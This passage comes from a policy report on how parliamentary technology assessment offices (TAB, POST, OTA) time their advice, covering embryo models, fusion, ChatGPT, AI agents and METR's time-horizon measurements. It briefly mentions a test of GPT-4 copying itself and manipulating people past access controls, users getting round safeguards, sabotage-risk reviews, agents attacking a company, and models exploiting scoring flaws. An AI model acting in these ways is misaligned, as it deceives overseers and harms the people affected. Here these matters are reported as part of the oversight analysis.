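Those groups soon published their results. Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of practice for the generation and use of human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) came out in July, and in November the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) set out a road map for current and future governance. The government moved more slowly. When a peer asked in July 2025 how it had assessed three ways to regulate the models, the health minister Baroness Merron replied that it had made no formal assessment. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the exchange in *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). An opinion article in PoliticsHome criticises Parliament for updating the underlying act only once in 35 years.

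POST's briefing came early enough for almost any legislative purpose, but sixteen months later the government had no assessment of its own to put before Parliament. POST also doesn't deserve credit for the scientists' code, since the POSTnote discussed such initiatives as already under way.

### Studies with a date to meet

In April 2019 the Bundestag debated blood tests that check a fetus for genetic conditions such as Down's syndrome. The tests had been on sale in Germany since 2012, and members disagreed about whether statutory health insurance should pay for them. TAB had been preparing a broader report on prenatal diagnosis. The committee accepted it on 3 April, the Bundestag printed it the next day, and its two authors presented it to the committee on 10 April, the day before the debate, which TAB itself calls only just in time.

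The report covered the medical and legal position and the ethical disputes, which suited a debate that was meant to air views and ended without a vote. A joint committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers was responsible for the decision on payment, and it approved coverage in individual cases that September. Insurers began paying in July 2022. Two years later, a cross-party group of Bundestag members was still asking for systematic monitoring of the consequences. A member who read the report on the evening of 10 April could have been well informed for the debate the next day, but would have had no time to request further work.

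TAB's fusion study was less closely tied to the parliamentary calendar. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. At the end of 2022, an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put in, and early in 2023 a German experiment kept a hot plasma going for eight minutes. The Bundestag's research committee held a hearing on 27 September 2023 that dealt mainly with fusion's opportunities and research funding. The committee then asked TAB to look at the gaps in knowledge.

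The printed study, the Bundestag's *Auf dem Weg zu einem möglichen Kernfusionskraftwerk* (2024), advises caution. Start-ups often promise fusion electricity within eight to ten years but tend to leave out central technical problems. One is the supply of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that would serve as fuel. The world's civilian supply will be enough for the large international experiment ITER, but perhaps not for the demonstration plant planned after it, and opening up new sources would take at least ten years. TAB wanted researchers to prioritise finding out whether power plants could produce their own tritium. It added that if countries meet their climate targets, fusion will probably come too late to help.

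The committee had held another hearing on 3 July 2024, on the legal framework for fusion plants. TAB's study includes a chapter on regulation. On the original schedule, members would have had the study more than three months before the hearing, but they accepted the finished version five months after it. The research ministry had launched a new funding programme for fusion in March 2024, the month in which TAB was supposed to finish.

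The delay happened to give the study a different audience, because TAB published it on 9 January 2025, during the election campaign that followed the governing coalition's collapse in November 2024. The list of press coverage on TAB's *Towards a possible fusion power plant* includes an article in *Die Zeit* that compared the findings with two parties' campaign promises. The next government still pursued fusion. In a roadmap of its technology strategy, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, it aims to establish the conditions for building a fusion power plant in Germany and plans a hub for magnetic fusion in 2026.

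POST's briefing on solar radiation modification came too late to inform a decision about public funding. Solar radiation modification means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. The briefing, *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, asks how effective governance might be established "as interest grows in outdoor research experiments". The newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reported the briefing in its July issue.

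By then a public research council had committed £10 million to four projects, in April 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* (2025). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state body that funds high-risk research, had a £56.8 million programme. Asked in July 2025 about a public consultation before outdoor trials, the minister replied that the agency was independent and its research cautious and controlled (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the same year members debated a petition to make such work illegal, as Boselius (2025) reports in *UK Parliament Debates a Petition on Making Geoengineering Illegal*. The Commons Library usually briefs members for petition debates, so they may have been briefed, but they did not have POST's study of governance.

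A POSTnote usually takes about eight months from question to publication, so POST would have needed the request by August 2024 to have a briefing ready before the April 2025 funding. Parliament made neither funding decision, so a timely briefing could only have helped members question ministers or press for conditions. The briefing may still be early enough to inform rules on larger outdoor experiments. Some legislatures have not waited for such advice. A report summarised in the newsletter counts 133 bills on solar radiation modification or weather modification in 38 American states since 2023, with bans in three of them.

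### Planned and actual delivery

TAB had planned to finish the fusion study in about four months, by March 2024. It had only ten working weeks for the whole study and interviewed ten experts between November 2023 and February 2024. The committee accepted the result on 4 December 2024, about a year after the start and more than eight months behind schedule, and publication took another five weeks. Because about nine months passed between the last interview and acceptance, faster research could have saved only a small part of the total time.

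TAB worked quickly partly because it had published a full report on fusion in 2002 and took the main headings from it, but it warned that it could treat some topics only in outline. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Critical remarks on the current TAB report on nuclear fusion* (2025), dated the day after the report's publication, lists passages it considers wrong or misleading, including a description of a planned prototype power plant. The committee had accepted the study on 4 December. Sibylle Günter, the institute's scientific director, writes that the institute received an advance copy from a service for journalists on 6 December and sent comments on 12 December, which the service passed to TAB. The institute runs fusion experiments and has an interest in the field's reputation, but it is well placed to find technical mistakes, and TAB could have used its comments during the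 long wait for acceptance.

Other TAB projects have slipped much further. At the end of 2019, TAB expected to finish in 2020 a study of digital technologies for people with disabilities. Its latest activity report lists completion of that study for 2026. A study of telemedicine began in 2019 and ended in 2024 or 2025, after the pandemic had made video consultations familiar to millions of patients. These are the slow cases, and calculating the average delay would require the planned and actual dates of every project. But they show that a project can continue despite a delay of several years.

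### OTA's speed and its closure

In 23 years OTA published about 750 reports and papers. A full assessment commonly took one to two years. The board had to approve the topic, a panel of outside experts and interested parties met several times to advise the staff, and many reviewers read the draft. Critics in Congress said the results often came too late for the relevant bill.

OTA's full studies were slow, so its staff also briefed committees and testified while a study was in progress, and wrote shorter papers on narrow questions. In March 1983, for example, the Reagan administration set out plans to use lie detectors more widely on federal employees. By November OTA had reviewed the research and reported little evidence to support using them for general screening. Congress restricted such tests by private employers in 1988. OTA's review was available throughout that debate, though unions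 and civil liberties groups were also pressing for the law.

OTA closed in September 1995, after the Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. They had promised smaller government and wanted to start by cutting Congress itself. OTA cost around $22 million a year, less than one per cent of the legislature's budget. The House voted at one stage to rescue the office, but the final agreement with the Senate did not save it.

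In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA had to become neutral because it served committees with rival views, and openly favouring one party would have made enemies who could cut its funds. Members of both parties came to regard its studies as fair, but few defended it passionately. No faction depended on it, and many ordinary members had little contact with an office that mainly served committees. Bimber attributes the closure chiefly to the budget politics of 1995, when a small agency without a strong constituency was an easy symbolic cut, rather than to bias or slow delivery. Slowness may have contributed indirectly, because members who never received an answer in time had little reason to fight for the office, but that is hard to test with a single closure.

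### Do legislators use the advice?

For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Caroline Kenny and colleagues surveyed and interviewed members of both Houses and parliamentary staff, and examined parliamentary documents. People in Parliament wanted research that was directly relevant to their work, came from a source they trusted, was easy to take in and arrived while it could still make a difference. They used it to scrutinise the government, but also to support positions they already held. This is better evidence than an office's own list of achievements because it also covers how members treat research in general. But people may overstate to an interviewer how much they rely on research, and the project was connected with POST, which had an interest in the findings.

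Timing is also difficult for the researchers who supply the evidence. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), policymakers often need an answer within weeks or months, while rigorous research on a new policy question takes years. A TA office can shorten the wait only if the underlying research already exists.

TAB reports that in 2023 it presented results in committees six times, the plenary debated its reports twice, and Bundestag papers mentioned it twelve times. The fusion study is number 14,352 in the series of these papers that started with the new parliament in October 2021. That works out at about 4,500 papers a year, so roughly one in 400 mentioned TAB. This share is a poor measure of TAB's quality, since most of the papers deal with matters it has never studied.

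The plenary debated two TAB reports in 2023, one in February on algorithms in digital media and their influence on public opinion, and one in April on data mining. TAB had nearly finished both reports at the end of 2019 and meant to submit them in the first half of 2020, so the debates took place about three years after the planned submission. A count of debates for 2023 includes both but does not show this delay.

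A mention in a parliamentary paper shows that somebody knew of a study, but not that the study changed anyone's mind. Members may cite a report after making up their minds, and opponents can quote the same report against each other. A common cause can also make a study look influential. The announcements of 2023 prompted POST, the scientists who wrote the code and the Nuffield Council to take up embryo models, so the code might well have looked the same without the POSTnote. POST's count of the debates and documents that cite its work has the same limitation.

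Counts can also miss influence. A committee might drop a badly drafted clause after a private conversation with TAB's staff without recording why. A member who decides not to table a question after reading a briefing leaves no record of that decision.

Published success stories have a different fault, which is that the offices choose them. Suppose an office completes 40 studies, and four of them clearly help to change a law. It will publicize those four. A reader who sees only these stories might conclude that assessments usually change laws, although 36 of the 40 had no clear effect on the law. The reader also couldn't tell whether timing mattered without the dates of the other 36, because punctual studies may fail as often as late ones. TAB's account of its prenatal report is one of these stories. The dates are precise and easy to believe, but TAB chose to highlight the case, and it does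 not report what members would have said without the study.

An office could get closer to an answer if, whenever it starts a study, it recorded the decision it hopes to inform and the date by which members need the result. It could then ask members which options they were considering before and after it delivered the study. These records would not prove cause and effect, but they would include the studies that failed.

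### Timing lessons

The cases give good support for scheduling a study by working back from the next decision, however new the technology is. Gene drives and solar radiation modification were both still research subjects when the offices reported on them. TAB took nearly six years and still reported in time for decisions about field trials, while POST reported too late for the decisions about public money. An office that looked only at the technology's maturity would have expected both studies to be early.

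Advice also seems to last longer when it does not depend on a forecast. OTA's distinction between body cells and reproductive cells still makes sense after forty years. TAB could say which evidence was missing for gene drives and fusion, and which choice or experiment should come next, without knowing whether either technology would succeed. Gaps in evidence may close faster in software than in biology and plasma physics, so such advice on AI would probably need more frequent revision.

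Delivery dates are unreliable for both long and short formats, as the gene drive, fusion and disability studies show. An extra nine months may do no harm if the technology stays in the laboratory, but a frontier AI developer can release several models in that time.

Early advice has not been enough to make legislatures act. Congress left gene therapy largely to health agencies, and the British government had not formally assessed the regulation of embryo models more than a year after POST's briefing. In both cases others acted in the meantime, but the legislatures' early knowledge had little visible effect.

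A fixed parliamentary date may help an office finish a study on time. The prenatal report came out eight days before its debate, and the office also had a hearing to aim for with its earlier ChatGPT study. But the fusion study missed a relevant hearing, so a date doesn't guarantee that a study will be ready. Two successes that the office itself publicised are also weak evidence for a general rule.

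Some lessons rest on one case each. The fusion study suggests that an earlier full assessment makes a rapid one easier, and that a ten-week study needs more outside checking before the committee accepts it. The gene drive project might suggest that an office should never let a long study depend on one person. These lessons are plausible and take little effort to follow. The fear that slow work can lead to an office's closure comes from OTA alone, and Bimber's account gives it little support.

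## What did the offices tell legislators about AI between 2023 and 2026?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 it had 100 million users a month. On 10 February the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to examine ChatGPT and comparable systems, focusing especially on schools, universities and vocational training, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). TAB's paper is dated 21 April, and the committee discussed it with outside experts at a public hearing on 26 April. German legislators therefore had an assessment 142 days after the release and 70 days after asking for it, less time than POST needs to produce a POSTnote.

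Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, recounts that OpenAI gave selected testers access to GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer model that learns from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types in. Specialists were already impressed by its prose and by the variety of tasks it could do without special training. ChatGPT later combined an improved version of GPT-3 with further training in conversation and a very simple chat window. The committee made its request more than two years after specialists had seen much of the underlying ability, and about ten weeks after the public had.

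### How TAB wrote the ChatGPT study

Steffen Albrecht, the TAB researcher who wrote the study, held a workshop with technology assessment researchers at KIT on 1 February, nine days before the formal order, and another with colleagues from the EPTA network on 15 March. He had no time to commission TAB's usual reports from outside experts. Little research on ChatGPT's effects existed yet, so he used social networks and online media more than TAB usually does. He acknowledges that he prioritized quickly collecting a lot of knowledge, experience and critical questions over established scientific evidence.

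While Albrecht was writing, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March, 32 days after the order. On 23 March it announced plug-ins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' online services. Albrecht could cover both because he kept adding new information until 24 March, and in a few cases after that. That left four weeks before publication, a large part of a ten-week project.

His evidence on GPT-4 came largely from OpenAI. The company had published test results and part of a safety report but withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, so his table of language models has question marks for both. His detailed account of training covers GPT-3 and ChatGPT, about which OpenAI had published far more. Legislators got a good explanation of how language models work, but it was based on models that OpenAI had already surpassed.

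### What the study told the Bundestag

Albrecht reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or internal numbers, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web. For ChatGPT, people then wrote sample answers and rated the model's own, and OpenAI used the ratings to make it better at conversation. Very poorly paid workers in Kenya labelled disturbing material for one of OpenAI's safety filters.

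Albrecht gives estimates of 189, 1,287 and 1,404 megawatt-hours for the electricity used to train GPT-3. The middle figure is roughly what 400 average German households use in a year. Three years after GPT-3 appeared, outsiders' estimates of such a basic fact about its training still differed by a factor of seven. Albrecht also warns that development was concentrating in a few wealthy companies while public research institutions lost importance.

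Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, an online forum for programmers, banned posts written with it because users had submitted large numbers of plausible but faulty answers. The science fiction publisher Clarkesworld received so many machine-written stories that it stopped taking submissions. Albrecht expected companies to automate at least part of their work with text and program code, including in professions that earlier computer technology had hardly touched. Citing other researchers, he expected this to change jobs, in some industries profoundly, rather than eliminate them.

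He concluded that people can use a system like ChatGPT responsibly only where they can judge the quality of its output or where factual accuracy matters less. ChatGPT often produced false statements in fluent prose and gave no reliable sources, and people tend to accept a machine's results uncritically. He examined these problems in scenarios that included a chatbot for people with psychological problems, automated journalism and a chatbot that answers citizens' questions for a public authority.

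One chapter covers education and research. Teachers hoped for less routine work and new ways of teaching, but feared that pupils would cheat in exams and fail to learn basic skills. Users under 18 needed their parents' consent. Some German schools avoided the data protection problem by using a teacher's account, others by using intermediaries that did not pass pupils' data on to OpenAI. Copyright law protects exam papers, so teachers would break it by pasting them into ChatGPT for marking. The committee could use findings like these immediately because they depended on existing law and OpenAI's terms at the time, not on the next model's capabilities.

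Albrecht's study also lists dangerous uses, including phishing, targeted disinformation, writing malicious programs and planning cyberattacks, and reports that users could still get round GPT-4's safeguards. A footnote describes a test of whether GPT-4 could reach the internet on its own, copy itself and manipulate people into helping it past access controls. The committee had asked for a broad study with a focus on education, which may explain why the test appears only in a footnote. The study does not explain how models are tested for such abilities, so a member who wanted to know would have had to ask at the hearing.

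### Questions in place of options

Albrecht gave less space to options for action than TAB's full reports do, because the field was so young and changing so fast. In his last chapter, he mostly raises questions about regulation, further technical development, public involvement and research.

Several of these are directly relevant to a legislature. The European Union's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, so he asked where the law had urgent gaps and whether existing statutes could close them. He also asked whether non-binding rules could take effect sooner, and suggested that ministries might need guidelines for their own use of language models. He thought it appropriate for the state to set the conditions under which companies develop and use such models. Three needs seemed especially pressing to him: more transparency about training data and model behaviour, a way to recognise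 machine-made text, and effective protection of users' data.

A list of questions suited a committee that was going to question experts five days later, but it was less useful to a member who wanted to know what Germany should argue for in Brussels. Without forecasting GPT-5, Albrecht could have compared, say, a duty to publish the sources of training data with a voluntary code. But TAB's options carry weight because all the parliamentary groups have accepted the report that contains them, and options based on four months of press coverage and social media could have damaged that standing. TAB mostly left options out, which brought it close to POST's normal practice.

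The AI Act later addressed two of his three pressing needs. The version adopted in 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and providers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Many other people had called for the same measures, so this is evidence that his priorities were sound more than that he influenced the Act.

### A new format and an unfinished project

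In its report for 2023, TAB calls the successful completion of the ChatGPT study within a few months "a further impetus" for the TA-Kompakt format. The wording suggests that there were other reasons too, and TAB was already publishing a series of short studies. TAB counts the ChatGPT study as a TA-Kompakt study in the same report, but it appeared as a background paper, and the published TA-Kompakt series begins with nuclear fusion.

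TAB finished six compact studies in 2024 and 2025, including one on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) and one on the analysis of employees' data in public administration. These two gave the Bundestag more advice on specific uses of AI. No other compact study described in TAB's reports was finished as quickly as the first, which took ten weeks.

The ChatGPT study was also part of a longer project on the potential and challenges of AI in education. TAB described it as an existing monitoring project on 13 February 2023, and in May 2026 still listed it as in progress, with completion due that year. The project has therefore taken at least 39 months.

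The comparison is a little unfair to the longer project, which is meant to follow research, development and practice over time. Nobody can do that in ten weeks, and the ChatGPT study was one of the project's results. It also helped that TAB was already working on AI in education when the committee's request arrived. But schools have had to rewrite their rules on homework and exams without the final report. If TAB monitors a subject for years, an interim paper each year would be more useful to the committee than a thorough account at the end.

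### Did horizon scanning notice language models?

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, TAB published a topic profile on conversational AI as part of its horizon scanning, *Sprich mit mir! Perspektiven für den Einsatz KI-basierter Dialogsysteme* (Peters, 2022). Peters wrote that AI dialogue systems were already part of many people's daily lives and described them as a new kind of interface between people and machines. He wrote that companies and public bodies could use them to improve their services and that they could help people with impaired sight, but he also saw considerable risks.

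The choice of subject was timely. It is weaker evidence that TAB foresaw a single system that could hold a conversation, write an essay and produce a working computer program, which is what surprised people about ChatGPT. Albrecht cites the profile to explain how chatbots work in general. He also cites earlier TAB publications on automated accounts in social media (2017), legal software (2019) and AI in public administration (2022). The office had evidently been following uses of AI for years, although the committee commissioned the ChatGPT study only after the launch.

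In 2023 TAB published ten topic profiles, chosen from 36 outlines. It selects topics partly for their relevance to public debate and for the chance that parliament may need to legislate. The subjects that year include deep-sea mining, meat grown from cells, hypersonic weapons, the metaverse and the analysis of employees' data. None of the titles mentions language models, but TAB delivered more than a hundred pages on ChatGPT in April of that year, and a ten-page introduction would have added little. The titles alone also don't show what the profiles discuss or what was in the 26 outlines that TAB set aside.

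There is more about AI in the 18 profiles for 2024 and 2025. They include one on generative AI in the creative industries, which deals with copyright and personality rights, and others on AI in football and in the treatment of rare cancers. TAB's *New topic briefs from horizon scanning* (2025) reports that the office produced 18 outlines in the second half of 2024 alone and selected five subjects. One was an update of an older profile on air taxis, so TAB can revise a profile when a technology has developed further, and AI seems an obvious candidate.

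Some subjects from horizon scanning later became larger studies. TAB published a profile on deepfakes in 2019, two years after the first deepfakes, and completed its compact study at least five years after the profile. It published a profile on the analysis of employees' data in 2023 and finished the compact study by the end of 2025. Horizon scanning may well have helped to put both subjects on the agenda, though members could also have read about them in the newspapers.

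### Agents and biological weapons

One of the subjects chosen in late 2024 was the AI agent, a system that carries out a task itself, such as booking a flight, rather than describing how to do it as a chatbot would. The February 2025 topic profile *Large Action Models* (Hille, 2025) concentrated on agents that combine a neural network with explicit rules. Developers train such a system on recordings of people clicking, scrolling and filling in forms, and it learns to operate websites and apps in the same way, including ones that were not in the recordings.

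Her main example is the R1, a small voice-controlled device from the start-up rabbit. The company shipped the first 100,000 in April 2024, and reviews ranged from enthusiastic to disappointed. To act for its owner, the R1 needs access to the owner's accounts with other companies. Hille reports that rabbit denied storing the login details but might still be able to see what happened during a session. She also discusses what an agent could infer from its owner's speech. If it inferred depression, for instance, it might plan a trip that avoided high buildings and bridges without telling the owner why.

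Hille wrote that the opportunities and risks of autonomous agents were still fairly unclear, and that nobody could discuss the consequences for people's control over their data on the basis of evidence until more people used the systems. This is the prediction problem of the Collingridge dilemma, described in a TAB publication about AI. Hille dealt with it sensibly by asking who would hold the passwords and interaction data, since legislators can inquire into a supplier's practice before millions of people buy the product.

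The profile was also up to date when it was published in February 2025, with a list of agents that runs to January. A full assessment with several rounds of review could hardly be that current. But developers had been selling or announcing agents since 2023, so even this early profile came after the first products.

The Bundestag has also ordered a full assessment of biotechnology and AI. According to TAB, it will examine which security risks arise as the two fields converge, and how research, regulation and international cooperation can prevent the spread of biological weapons. In May 2026 the project was among TAB's new commissions and had no published findings. At the time of the ChatGPT study, legislators could learn about homework and spam by watching how people used the chatbot, but they would want to know about the risk of biological weapons before anyone had tried to make them with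 AI. If the assessment takes as long as the project on education, TAB will have to revise its description of AI models several times, because their abilities will keep changing during the work.

TAB has also begun to use generative AI itself. An internal working group tests it for scientific analysis, and TAB has published guidelines for its use. This experience should help staff judge developers' claims, although trying out a chatbot at work is very different from testing it for dangerous abilities.

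### POST and the other offices

POST split its introduction to AI into two papers. POSTbrief 57, from December 2023, explains what AI is and how it works, and POSTnote 708, from January 2024, covers the policy implications. The split suits a fast-moving subject because an office can revise a technical explanation without reopening the policy discussion. Both papers came out more than a year after ChatGPT's release and after the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Members who wanted a briefing for the summit had to get it elsewhere, for instance from the Commons Library.

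Later work is more specific. POST's 2024 horizon scan covered AI, and in late 2025 POST published a note on AI and employment. By then, researchers could draw on three years of experience with chatbots at work, whereas Albrecht had to rely mainly on expectations when he wrote about jobs. One of the May 2026 rapid responses is about the digital targeting system that the British armed forces plan to use to connect sensors and weapons. Members can ask ministers precise questions about a system like this, such as who approves a target and what happens when the software is wrong.

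Other offices have also worked on AI, partly together. The EPTA network discussed generative AI at its 2023 conference in Barcelona and devoted its 2024 report to AI and democracy. The network also has a more immediate benefit. At his workshop in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, Albrecht could ask colleagues in other countries what they knew. The Austrian parliament receives short monitoring papers on new technologies, which its advisers can update. Updating may be the most useful habit for AI, because a briefing that nobody revises keeps circulating with an old description of what models can do.

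### Training, dangers, agents and uses

The offices' work on AI is mostly about the effects of using it. The table covers five TAB projects. For the studies on deepfakes, education and biotechnology, it relies on the guiding questions and short summaries TAB has published, though a study can go beyond its guiding question.

| Work | Training | Dangerous capabilities | Agents | Effects of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
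| ChatGPT study, 2023 (Albrecht) | Data, human labour, energy and costs, mainly for GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Phishing, disinformation, malicious code; self-copying in a footnote | Plug-ins that let ChatGPT act through other services | Main subject, from offices and clinics to schools |
| Large Action Models, 2025 (Hille) | How a model learns from demonstrations | Fraud and misuse of personal access data | Main subject | Privacy, trust and freedom of choice |
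| Deepfakes, finished by 2025 (TAB) | Outside the guiding question | Deception and other misuse | Outside the guiding question | Legal certainty and trust in information |
| AI in education, due in 2026 (TAB) | Outside the guiding question | Outside the guiding question | Outside the guiding question | Main subject |
| Biotechnology and AI, new (TAB) | Outside the guiding question | Main subject: the spread of biological weapons | Outside the guiding question | Security of research |

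Training appears mainly as background. Albrecht writes about it at length, but to explain a finished product and its harm to workers and the environment. None of the five guiding questions is about what parliament should know or do while a developer is training its next model. One reason is surely that committees and parliamentary groups propose the topics, and they hear about a model when their constituents start using it. Another is that an office could have reported little even if the committee had asked, as OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 shows.

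Dangerous capabilities were covered in only a few passages in 2023 but are the main subject of a study in the new programme. The committee could make that change without a forecast because it only had to consider the possible harm serious enough to study before the evidence was complete.

### Statements that later events have tested

Albrecht wrote in April 2023 that it seemed questionable to keep enlarging language models up to the technical or financial limits, because the expected progress did not justify the resources. He based this on a 2021 article, written before ChatGPT existed, though elsewhere in the study he also reports that some researchers expected larger models to gain further abilities. Developers went on to spend far more on computation, and their models improved much faster than his judgment implied, partly because of their size and partly because developers found better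 training methods and let models compute for longer before answering. A legislator who took the passage as a sign that progress was about to slow would have been badly misinformed, although test results cannot settle whether the gains are worth the money and electricity, which is a question of values.

Albrecht was also sceptical about the models' mathematical ability. ChatGPT had told one tester that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 working out tax deductions, he doubted the result because of the errors people had observed in ChatGPT. His description of ChatGPT was accurate, but he applied evidence about one model to its successor. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI had solved some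 of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An office that reports a weakness should at least give the model and the test date alongside it, because readers will otherwise assume the weakness applies to the technology in general.

Albrecht wrote that AI could not automate programming completely but could make it considerably easier and faster. The claim about ease and speed has held up very well. Complete automation was out of reach when he wrote, but AI has since become able to do much more of the work. By 2026 it wrote most of the code at the leading developers, and agents often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although people still directed and checked much of the work. A committee planning computer science courses in 2023 would have needed to know how fast AI's programming ability was improving, but Albrecht had no measurements of that to give it.

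Albrecht's remarks on trends have proved more accurate. He said that hardly anyone could foresee where the research would go, but he named three developments that were already visible: models that handle images and sound as well as text, models linked to other software, and smaller models that need less computing power. All three continued. One of his examples was a plug-in that let ChatGPT send e-mails as well as write them, and by the time of Hille's profile, companies were selling agents that could do much more. Hille also describes a family of action models from the software company Salesforce, the smallest of which is meant to run on the user's own device. Albrecht got these trends right by looking closely at what developers had just released, and he gave no dates or probabilities that could have turned out wrong.

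Hille's profile was already out of date on one technical point when it was published. She wrote that agents built on language models need special programming interfaces to use other software, while large action models can operate an ordinary screen. But from October 2024, a test version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which she lists as a language-model agent, could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. She also notes that Salesforce's action models were based on language models. Agents built on language models have since become the most common kind.

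The error has limited consequences because her questions about passwords, recorded behaviour and hidden influence on users' decisions apply to both kinds of agent. A legislator who used the profile to decide which products to watch would have focused on a small part of the market, but the profile would still have been almost as useful for questioning a supplier about access to customers' accounts.

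## How far does an office's evidence trail the newest models?

When Albrecht wrote about ChatGPT in early 2023, he could not know how good models would be at mathematics two years later, because those models did not exist yet. He also could not know the size of GPT-4, but only because OpenAI did not disclose it.

Some capabilities are *unobserved*. A developer often learns what a model can do only late in training or afterwards, and users find further abilities after release, for instance by connecting the model to other software. A legal right to read the developer's files does not help here, because the files contain no record of these capabilities. Other capabilities are *undisclosed*, meaning that the developer has measured them, or its staff rely on them every day, but legislators have not heard of them. A law, an agreement or even a well-aimed question at a hearing can help legislators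 learn about these. Collingridge wrote about effects that nobody could have known in 1908, but developers already know much of what parliaments do not know about frontier AI.

### From training to a vote

The information lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and legislators getting usable evidence of it. It builds up through training, internal deployment, testing, release, publication, briefing and decision, though some steps overlap.

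A model gains most of its abilities in training, when only the developer can examine it. The developer's staff learn a great deal more about it during internal deployment, when it can already do harm. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, argued in a January 2025 post that testing before public release does not adequately manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released.

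Outside testing takes time even when the developer cooperates. To make the measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a model on a few practice tasks to find suitable tools and settings. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether any successes came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

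METR publishes a result once the model is public and the staff trust the estimate. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added its result 77 days later, on 3 February 2026. TAB needed less time for its entire ChatGPT study. METR also skips some releases. In the spring of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement, so an adviser who relied on that page alone would have been describing older models.

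Claude Opus 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, has left a fairly good trail of dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version takes part in security tests | Before release |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases the model | 0 |
| 20 February | METR publishes its measurement | 15 |
| 12 March | METR publishes a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model | 35 |
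| 8 May | METR publishes a review of Anthropic's case that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | 92 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes an incident from the January tests | 216 |

The start of internal deployment is unclear. The September date is late because Anthropic found the incident in its own records only in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A developer can hold evidence for seven months without looking at it, and a right of access would have brought that evidence to parliament sooner only if someone had used that right to search the developer's records.

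POST usually takes about eight months to produce a POSTnote. If a member had asked it about Opus 4.6 on the day of the model's release, the POSTnote would have appeared in early October, after METR had published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Outsiders learned of Anthropic's "Model 2" at least 30 days after the company had it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July, when Model 2 was in internal use only. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its most capable model with outside users. The press had the news by 14 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

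If the Bundestag had ordered a study on 14 August and TAB had worked as fast as it did on ChatGPT, members would have had the result on 23 October, 100 days after 15 July. Anthropic's silence would account for 30 of those days and TAB's work for 70. A POSTnote would have taken about eight months instead of 70 days. Once a developer has disclosed something, parliament can therefore easily be responsible for most of the remaining delay, and a new disclosure law would not shorten parliament's part. This calculation excludes the unknown period before 15 July and everything Anthropic did not publish in August.

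TAB's hypothetical study would also have come out 13 days before METR published two important reviews of Anthropic on 5 November. An office cannot avoid such accidents by working faster, but it can add a page to the study afterwards.

The last step, from briefing to decision, depends on the parliamentary calendar and may take longer than all the others together. A hearing can be quick, though hearing evidence is still some way from passing a law. On 26 August 2026, METR published its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) presented METR's evidence to a subcommittee 35 days later, on 30 September. Painter is METR's president, so the senators heard directly from an organisation that had examined the evidence, with no assessment office in between.

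### How fast the frontier moves

To judge how much a delay matters, an office needs some idea of how much models change in the meantime. METR's measure is the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

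*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

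GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, but its success rate varied from task to task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because the old tasks had become too easy for the models. It had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable.

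If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup> in *m* months, or about 1.6 in seventy days (2.3 months). The rate of progress varies by task and period. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The table uses both rates.

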